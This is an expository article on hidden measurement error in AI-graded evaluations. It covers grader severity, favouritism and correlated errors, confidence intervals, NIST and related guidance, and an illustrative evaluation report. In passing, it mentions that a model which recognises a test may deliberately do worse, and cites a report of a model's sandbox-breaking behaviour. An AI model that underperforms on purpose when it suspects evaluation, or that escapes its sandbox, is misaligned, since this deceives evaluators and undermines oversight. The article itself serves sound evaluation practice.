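In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing had three AI graders judge 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing varied the wording of the grading prompt and repeated the grading, then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the benchmark's average score.

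| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences in severity between graders | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders' disagreements about particular items | 16.7% |
| Graders' different reactions to the prompt | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The sources that involve graders add up to 73%, and they still made up at least 68% whichever grader Messing left out. Random variation between repeated gradings contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts with eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Across the study's applications, the choice of grader usually mattered most, and temperature and repetition mattered much less.

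Another application used 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three AI graders each judged every contest with five different prompts. Messing used the average over all 15 combinations of grader and prompt as the target and checked how often a 95% confidence interval from a single combination contained it. With 100 contests the intervals performed reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the additional data narrowed each interval around that combination's estimate.

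Averaging also brought the verdicts closer to those of human voters. When the graders scored answers from 1 to 5, agreement with the voters rose from 67.0% for a single grader to 72.5% for the average. When the graders chose directly between two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

A developer can also exploit the noise by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing projects that if a developer tests 27 equally good versions with one grader and one prompt, the best score will be about 41 Elo points too high, enough to make an evenly matched model appear to have a 56% chance of winning. Averaging over three graders and five prompts reduces the projected error to 7 points.

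The 43.8% from severity matters for a claim such as "94% of this model's responses are safe", but most of it cancels when the same graders compare two models. The analysis has no term for favouritism towards particular models, the grader error that matters most for a ranking.

### Why more items do not remove favouritism

If a grader likes a model's style, it is likely to favour that model on item after item. More items therefore give a more precise estimate of the grader's opinion without correcting it, just as more runs could not reduce the model-by-prompt variance in the earlier design. Suppose that the model-by-grader variance, which measures favouritism, is 4 and that each graded answer has a residual variance of 400. The error variance of a model's average score in a comparison is:

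error variance = model-by-grader variance / graders + residual variance / (items × graders)

| Items | Graders | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 4 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1.1 points |

Using four graders instead of one cuts the error variance to a quarter and takes 1,600 gradings, whereas having one grader score ten times as many items takes 4,000 gradings and hardly reduces the error variance.

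The last row assumes that the residual errors of different graders are independent. But part of the residual may come from the models, since each is better at some items than others and every grader sees the same answers. If this accounts for 300 of the 400 units, the error variance with four graders is 1.81, which is still less than half the error variance with 4,000 items and one grader.

Anand measured model-by-grader variance on items from three public benchmarks and on a set chosen to separate models well. Nine AI graders scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. A system here is one of 14 models with one of three prompt set-ups. With a single grader, the generalizability coefficient cannot rise above this limit, however many items there are:

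limit = system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

| Items from | Limit with all nine graders | Limit with six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already on the panel, so the right-hand column is a better guide for someone choosing a grader today. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 items would take five of the current graders, or 25 graders if all nine count as suitable.

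Better grading instructions can help as much as adding graders. Anand's main study used one general set of instructions for every item. With MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers (available for some items), the limit for a comparable set of systems and graders rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3.

Asking graders which of two answers is better raised the limit to 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.00, although only 11 systems had complete data. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied widely between systems, so it would not cancel out in a ranking. An evaluator should therefore present every pair in both orders.

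Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. After conversion to a 0–5 scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest difference that one grader could reliably detect on the benchmark's 80 items. That threshold is for comparing two unrelated systems. Many papers compare a model before and after a change in its training, and the two versions probably share much of the style that a grader likes or dislikes. If so, some of the favouritism cancels and the true threshold is lower.

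### Severity and version changes in essay grading

A grader's correlation with human scores does not measure its severity, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In the pre-registered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI graders each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

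Eleven of the AI graders also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had marked independently. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the range of the AI graders' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. The standard deviation of the AI graders' averages was also 8 to 15 times that of the two people's, so the wider range isn't only due to there being more AI graders.

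All five version changes in the study shifted severity. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score on the Brazilian essays by 133 points, so a school that updated its grader between two years could mistake the change for a sharp decline in its pupils' writing. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

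Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which graders agreed best with human scores, though the test could have detected only large changes. Sunkavalli also expected version changes to alter severity but not agreement with human scores, yet agreement changed in four of the five cases.

Repeated grading made the scores stable but not accurate. One or two gradings were enough to reach 0.80 on the dependability coefficient, which measures how well a grader reproduces its own scores. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best AI grader's scores were further from the human scores than the two trained people's scores were from each other.

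Song, Lee and Jiao found a different result for severity in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Two trained people and seven AI models scored 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The AI graders differed less in severity than the people did. The variance in severity on the two types of task was 0.04 and 0.00 for the AI graders and 0.09 and 0.10 for the people. But the AI graders disagreed much more about individual texts. The residual variance, which includes this disagreement, was 0.31 and 0.40 for the AI graders and 0.07 and 0.09 for the people. With two graders and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.71 for AI graders and 0.81 for people.

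The AI graders in this study received sample texts for several score levels, which may have made them more alike in severity. Sunkavalli's graders had only written instructions. Song and colleagues had only two human graders, however, so their estimate of how much human graders differ in severity is very rough.

Mixing human and AI graders improved reliability in some cases. One person and two AI models gave more reliable scores than three AI models. But for one task type, adding a second AI model to one person and one AI model lowered reliability, because all graders had equal weight and the less consistent AI scores then made up two thirds of the average.

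### Does agreement between graders show that they are right?

Evaluators often cite agreement between AI graders as evidence that scores are credible. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), for example, reports an agreement coefficient of 0.867 among four AI graders, two from OpenAI and two from Google, although it also had people check the gradings. Agreement is evidence of reliability because it shows that other graders of the same kind would give similar scores. But if the graders all overrate long or confident answers, they will agree on the wrong ranking. A variance analysis will not reveal this, because it counts a preference shared by every grader as a real difference between models.

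One such preference could be for longer answers. On the public benchmarks that Anand studied, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdicts when 21 AI graders chose between two answers. The two studies used different grading methods, and neither measure shows whether graders favor length itself, since a longer answer may be better. A direct test would be to pad an answer without improving it and see whether the score rises.

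A grader can be almost perfectly consistent and still be badly biased. In the study by Norman and colleagues, one small model had a reliability of 0.992 on repeated gradings. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but answers in one position won about 69% of the time.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven AI graders rated texts and images using four slightly different wordings of each grading prompt. Choi and colleagues estimated a hidden quality for each text or image, and how that quality translated into a rating under each wording. For images, the estimated qualities had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but the graders' ratings hardly correlated with human ratings. For texts, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues suggest that the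 graders judged the same quality as people on the text tasks but used the scale differently, while on the image tasks they may have judged something else. The hidden quality is whatever one grader's ratings have in common across wordings, so, like a true score, it need not be the attribute the grader was meant to rate.

AI graders can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. The variance components for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays imply that two AI graders' three-run averages correlate at about 0.77, but the AI graders' average correlation with the human scores was 0.52. Random error in the human scores could explain the whole gap only if those scores had a reliability of about 0.34. For comparison, two trained people's scores on the English essays correlated at 0.62 or more. The Brazilian scores came from correction websites that give little information about their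 markers, so their reliability could be low, but the AI graders may also share standards that the human markers do not.

Shared mistakes make a panel of graders less informative than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives:

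effective number of graders = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine graders agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent graders.

More accurate graders are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several possible causes of correlated errors, including similar training, overly literal reading of the instructions and reluctance to give top marks, but its data could not separate them.

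Reliability can therefore improve much faster than accuracy. In a test on summaries, Anand increased the number of graders from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96. But ignoring ties, the share of pairs of systems that the AI graders ranked in the same order as three human experts rose only from about 80% to 86%.

### What can human labels settle?

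Scores from trained people can show how severe an AI grader is and help to correct it. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to adjust each grader's average, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Before the adjustment, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed with one severe grader. The adjustment cut this to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed, because one correction for all essays cannot remove a grader's mistakes about particular ones.

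To detect favouritism, an evaluator has to compare the grader's errors between models, which takes many human-labelled answers from each model. If an AI grader disagrees with people as often as the one in *Beyond Case Law* did, an evaluator with 100 labelled answers per model can reliably detect only favouritism of more than about 9 points. With 400 per model, the threshold falls to about 4.5 points.

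The raw rate of agreement with human labels can be misleading. If 94% of responses are safe, a grader that calls everything safe will agree with accurate labels 94% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader that calls everything safe has a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues report that about 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But by this formula, 85% agreement and one-third chance agreement give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties, which probably explains part of the gap.

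Human labels also contain mistakes, and these can make independent graders look as if they share errors. If three AI graders each make independent mistakes on 5% of two-way choices and 3% of the human labels are wrong, each grader will match about 92% of the labels, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker graders. Those graders made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels had little effect. The correlation of 0.56 among the leading models is harder to interpret, because wrong labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

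Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that agreement with human labels measures consistency with a reference, not absolute correctness. If people share an AI grader's preference for fluent or lengthy answers, even perfect agreement would not reveal it. For some tasks, an evaluator can check the labels without relying on opinion, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. For an essay, the best available check may be a panel of experts who mark independently. Their disagreements show how much random error the reference contains, but not whether they share a bias.

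## What should a capability evaluation report about error?

Evaluators who know how much a score varies across runs, prompts and graders can help readers only by publishing that information, and few do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Some of those makers, however, only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

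Even a published standard error may not be justified by how the items were sampled. The usual standard error for performance on a type of question assumes that the items are a random sample of such questions, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain.

The review's percentages are approximate because its own coding contains grader error. Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 across the questions. The percentages also exclude benchmarks that AI companies release outside conferences.

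Information about graders is often missing too. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban selected the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

### Error bars in company charts

AI companies often publish average scores without error bars. Arawjo reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that almost all the bars they do publish extend one standard error in each direction, and that many have no clear label. Scale AI's leaderboard, for instance, labels its bars only as a "range". The one exception Arawjo found was METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which labels its bars as 95% confidence intervals.

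Readers tend to conclude that two models differ if their error bars do not touch. But if the models have the same expected score and the same standard error, bars of one standard error will not touch about 16% of the time. With 95% intervals this happens only about 0.6% of the time, so Arawjo's advice to use them would prevent many false conclusions. It would also hide some real differences, especially when both models take the same items, because a paired comparison could then detect a difference even if the intervals overlap. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore also report the standard error of the difference.

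### Scores from November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test, while the older Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Even if each model tried each vulnerability only once, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so luck cannot explain an 8.3-point lead. Anthropic had disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards, so refusals probably do not explain it either. It would be more useful to ask whether the newer model had seen more of these vulnerabilities in training.

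Luck is a more serious possibility on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. By Wang's rule of thumb for single runs, a 2.5-point gap at this level is significant only if the benchmark has at least about 1,500 items. A reader needs the number of items and runs to judge whether Gemini's lead is statistically significant.

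When a score informs a safety decision, readers also need to know the threshold. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biological risk threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, accepts that decision but asks what higher number would have met the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether more generous graders would have changed the decision.

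### What existing guidance asks for

In a 2024 paper for Anthropic, Evan Miller urged researchers to report a standard error with every score and to adjust it when questions come in related groups. Suppose a reading test has 40 passages with five questions each, and results on questions about the same passage correlate at 0.3. The correct standard error is then 48% larger than the one that treats all 200 questions as independent.

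In January 2026, NIST announced voluntary draft guidance on benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants evaluators to state which capability they are assessing and how people will use the results, to give confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid claims that go beyond the test.

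The NIST draft covers variation between runs and between items more fully than variation between prompts. It warns that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, though either may add random or systematic variation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes this warning and asks NIST to also recommend that evaluators measure how scores change when they reword the prompts or alter the environment. The comment also asks for evaluators to report how much results on each task vary between runs.

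NIST's statistical report, AI 800-3, is more exact about what a standard error covers. Keller and colleagues want evaluators to choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics. Their tests of 22 models show why the choice matters. The usual standard error (the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items) is too large for benchmark accuracy but correct for generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

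The International Network gives more detailed advice about graders and records. It tells evaluators to run each item several times, document the number of runs, and compare an AI grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. It also tells them to keep complete logs of the model's work and the grader's. It lets evaluators choose a suitable measure of uncertainty.

According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results carry over from the test to real conditions. Internal validity usually means that the result has the cause the evaluator claims, rather than, for example, a faulty grader. Random error most directly affects reproducibility. But an evaluator could get reproducible results by repeating a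 test with the same unsuitable prompt, so reproducibility cannot replace the other two requirements.

### A reporting order

An evaluator can use this guidance and the evidence on runs, prompts and graders to write a report with eight parts. The report should state its claim first because readers cannot tell which variation is error until they know what the score is supposed to estimate.

1. The capability claimed and the estimand. In an earlier example, the same model had a 60% average success rate but only an 8% chance of solving an item five times in a row.

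2. The facets that the evaluator varied, held fixed or never examined. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, points out that people run different versions of a benchmark under the same name. It also finds that faults in the services through which evaluators reach models are the largest source of evaluation errors. A reader who knows that an evaluator used only one service can look for results from another.

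3. The numbers of items, prompts, runs and graders, each given separately. The total number of attempts is not enough because, for a claim about a whole kind of task, new items improve precision more than repeated runs do.

4. The variance components, or at least separate figures for the spread across runs, prompts and graders. Other evaluators can use these to work out whether their own budgets should go on more runs or more prompts.

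5. A standard error that names what it covers. Arawjo found that Anthropic described some of its error bars as the result of resampling "within problems". If this means resampling the attempts at each problem, the bars cover luck between runs but not the choice of problems.

6. Known systematic errors and their direction. The direction can be useful even when the size is unknown. If a grader is too strict, a model that passes a minimum standard would also have passed with a fair grader. Sometimes the direction is unknown too. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign that a model recognised the test, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. A model that recognises a test might try harder or deliberately do worse.

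7. The chance of error at any threshold that matters to a decision. The evaluator should give the threshold itself and say which mistake the percentage describes.

8. The result for each item, so that others can check the analysis or do a different one.

### Why a reliability coefficient is not enough

Reliability depends on how widely the models differ, so a benchmark can have a high reliability coefficient even if it cannot separate the leading models. Suppose the scores of 40 models, ranging from very small to leading, have a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.95. The standard error of a score is then about 3.4 points. If one leading model is truly 2 points better than another, it will score higher only about 66% of the time.

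A reader who saw only the coefficient of 0.95 might trust the order of the leading models. The standard error would show that a 2-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between them. The coefficient is still useful for sorting all 40 models, so an evaluator should report both, along with the group of models used to calculate the coefficient.

Measures of agreement between graders have the same weakness. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on one such measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when scores decide whether a company may deploy a model. If two graders each misjudge 2% of answers, independently of one another, their alpha will be about 0.92 when half of the answers are safe. When 94% are safe, it will be about 0.73, below Caban's minimum, although the graders make mistakes at the same rate. The evaluator should therefore publish the error rates for safe and unsafe answers as well as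 the coefficient.

### Evidence of validity needs its own place

Evaluators should report evidence of validity separately from the standard error, because readers disagree about whether random error affects validity. If evaluators state only that a benchmark has "high validity", readers cannot tell whether its scores are precise, whether capability affects them, or whether they suit a particular decision.

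Reporting the evidence separately lets readers apply whichever account of validity they hold. Those who treat validity as a correlation will look for correlations with other measures of the capability, and can use the variance components to see how much random error weakens them. Those who hold the causal account will look for evidence that changing the capability changes the score, for instance from a model tested before and after relevant training. Those who hold a use-based account will look for evidence of how well the score predicts results in the intended setting, and whether the remaining error could change the decision.

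Caban instead combines several kinds of fault in one figure. If an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal through poor tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through grading, Caban multiplies the remaining shares and concludes that at most 42% is left. Caban presents this as a rough conceptual bound, which is a useful reminder that small faults add up. But an evaluator who reported only the 42% would not show which fault to repair, and this matters because repeated grading may fix inconsistent marking but cannot improve a badly chosen task.

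### An example report

"The model scored 63%" is a poor report because it gives readers no way to judge the score. The table shows a better one, with invented numbers. In this example, a company wants to know whether a model can repair faults in its software, and will buy the model only if it can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is above 60%.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
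| Claim and estimand | Average success in one attempt at repairing faults like the company's, over instructions that its staff might write |
| Facets | Varied: faults, prompts and runs. Fixed: agent software, tools and grader. Never examined: the service that hosts the model |
| Numbers | 300 faults drawn at random from 5,000; 5 prompts drawn at random from 80 that staff wrote; 2 runs of every fault with every prompt; 1 AI grader |
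| Sources of the standard error | Choice of faults: 2.0 points. Choice of prompts: 1.3 points. Runs and remaining variation: 0.7 points |
| Score | 63%, with a standard error of 2.5 points that covers faults, prompts and runs but not the grader |
| Systematic error | Staff marked a random 200 of the answers. The grader rejected 10 that they accepted and accepted 4 that they rejected, so the score is about 3 points too low. The corrected score is 66%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The model may have seen some of the faults in training, which would make the score too high by an unknown amount |
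| Threshold | A model with a true success rate of exactly 60% would get a corrected score of 66% or more about 3% of the time |
| Item-level data | All 3,000 results, with the fault, prompt, run and verdict for each |
| Evidence of validity | Engineers judged 285 of the 300 faults typical of the company's work. On 50 unpublished faults, which staff graded, the model succeeded 64% of the time, with a standard error of 6.8 points |

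The corrected score has a larger standard error because 200 human verdicts give only an estimate of the grader's bias. That estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, which the evaluator combines with the original 2.5 by adding their squares and taking the square root. The International Network recommends prediction-powered inference, a more refined version of this approach.

The correction changes the company's decision. Given only the uncorrected score of 63% and its standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the company would reject the model, because it would need a score of at least 64.1% to be confident enough. After the correction, the required score is 65.1% and the model's score is 66%, so the company would accept it.

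The statement about training data might change the decision back. The model did almost as well on the unpublished faults, but with only 50 of them the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 77%. A cautious company would test more unpublished faults before buying. Rerunning the original 300 would not help, because the results would still include any advantage the model gained from seeing those faults in training.

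### Releasing results for each item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever this is legal and ethical. Every evaluation already produces these records, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, to show that a common format is feasible.

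Such data make comparisons more precise, because outsiders can do a paired analysis only if they have the results for each item.

They also help people find faulty items. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. Some agents had looked overconfident only because the answer key was wrong. Transcripts, which record everything an agent did, also showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations of the benchmark's rules. Nobody could have learned this from the final scores.

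Some datasets in the OpenEval archive have results from only 11 models, which can be too few to tell whether an item is flawed. The correlation between success on one item and the total score then has a standard error of about 0.3, so an item that seems to favour weak models may be sound.

The main objection to publication is that developers may train on the released items, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later scores. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST testing programme that keeps its data hidden from developers. An evaluator can avoid much of this risk by publishing the scores under code numbers and withholding the questions and answers. Outsiders can still calculate standard errors and paired differences. They cannot check whether the questions suit the claim, so the evaluator should let an independent reviewer read the questions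 in confidence.

### What to keep when money is short

The International Network regards what evaluators with small budgets should prioritise as an open question. Much of the reporting order costs almost nothing to follow, because evaluators only have to write down decisions they have already made. The expensive parts are extra attempts and human grading.

The best way to shrink an evaluation is often to make fewer attempts at each task. The invented evaluation used 3,000 attempts and had a standard error of 2.5 points. If the evaluator ran only one attempt at each of the 300 faults and drew a prompt afresh from the 80 each time, the standard error would be about 2.8 points with a tenth as many attempts. But the evaluator could not then tell how much of the variation came from prompts and how much from runs. A small pilot study with repeated runs on some of the faults would give a rough answer.

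Cutting the human grading would do more harm when the grader is an AI model. With 50 human verdicts instead of 200, the standard error of the estimated bias would double to 3.7 points. With none, the evaluator would not have discovered that the grader was too strict. If a program can check the answers exactly, as with many mathematics problems, the evaluator needs only a brief check of the program.

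Searching for the best prompt costs money and uses up test items. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, reserving 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings. On a 200-item benchmark, this might leave 50 for the final score, and the standard error for single runs in the earlier example would rise from 3.5 to 6.9 points. An evaluator measuring average performance over ordinary prompts does not need this search and can use all 200 items for the score.

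An evaluator who can publish only one thing besides the score and the claim should publish the item-level results with a record of the conditions. Other people can use them to calculate a standard error, compare the model with a later one, or correct the score if somebody finds a fault in the grader. They may be unable to repeat the evaluation later if the company has withdrawn the model.
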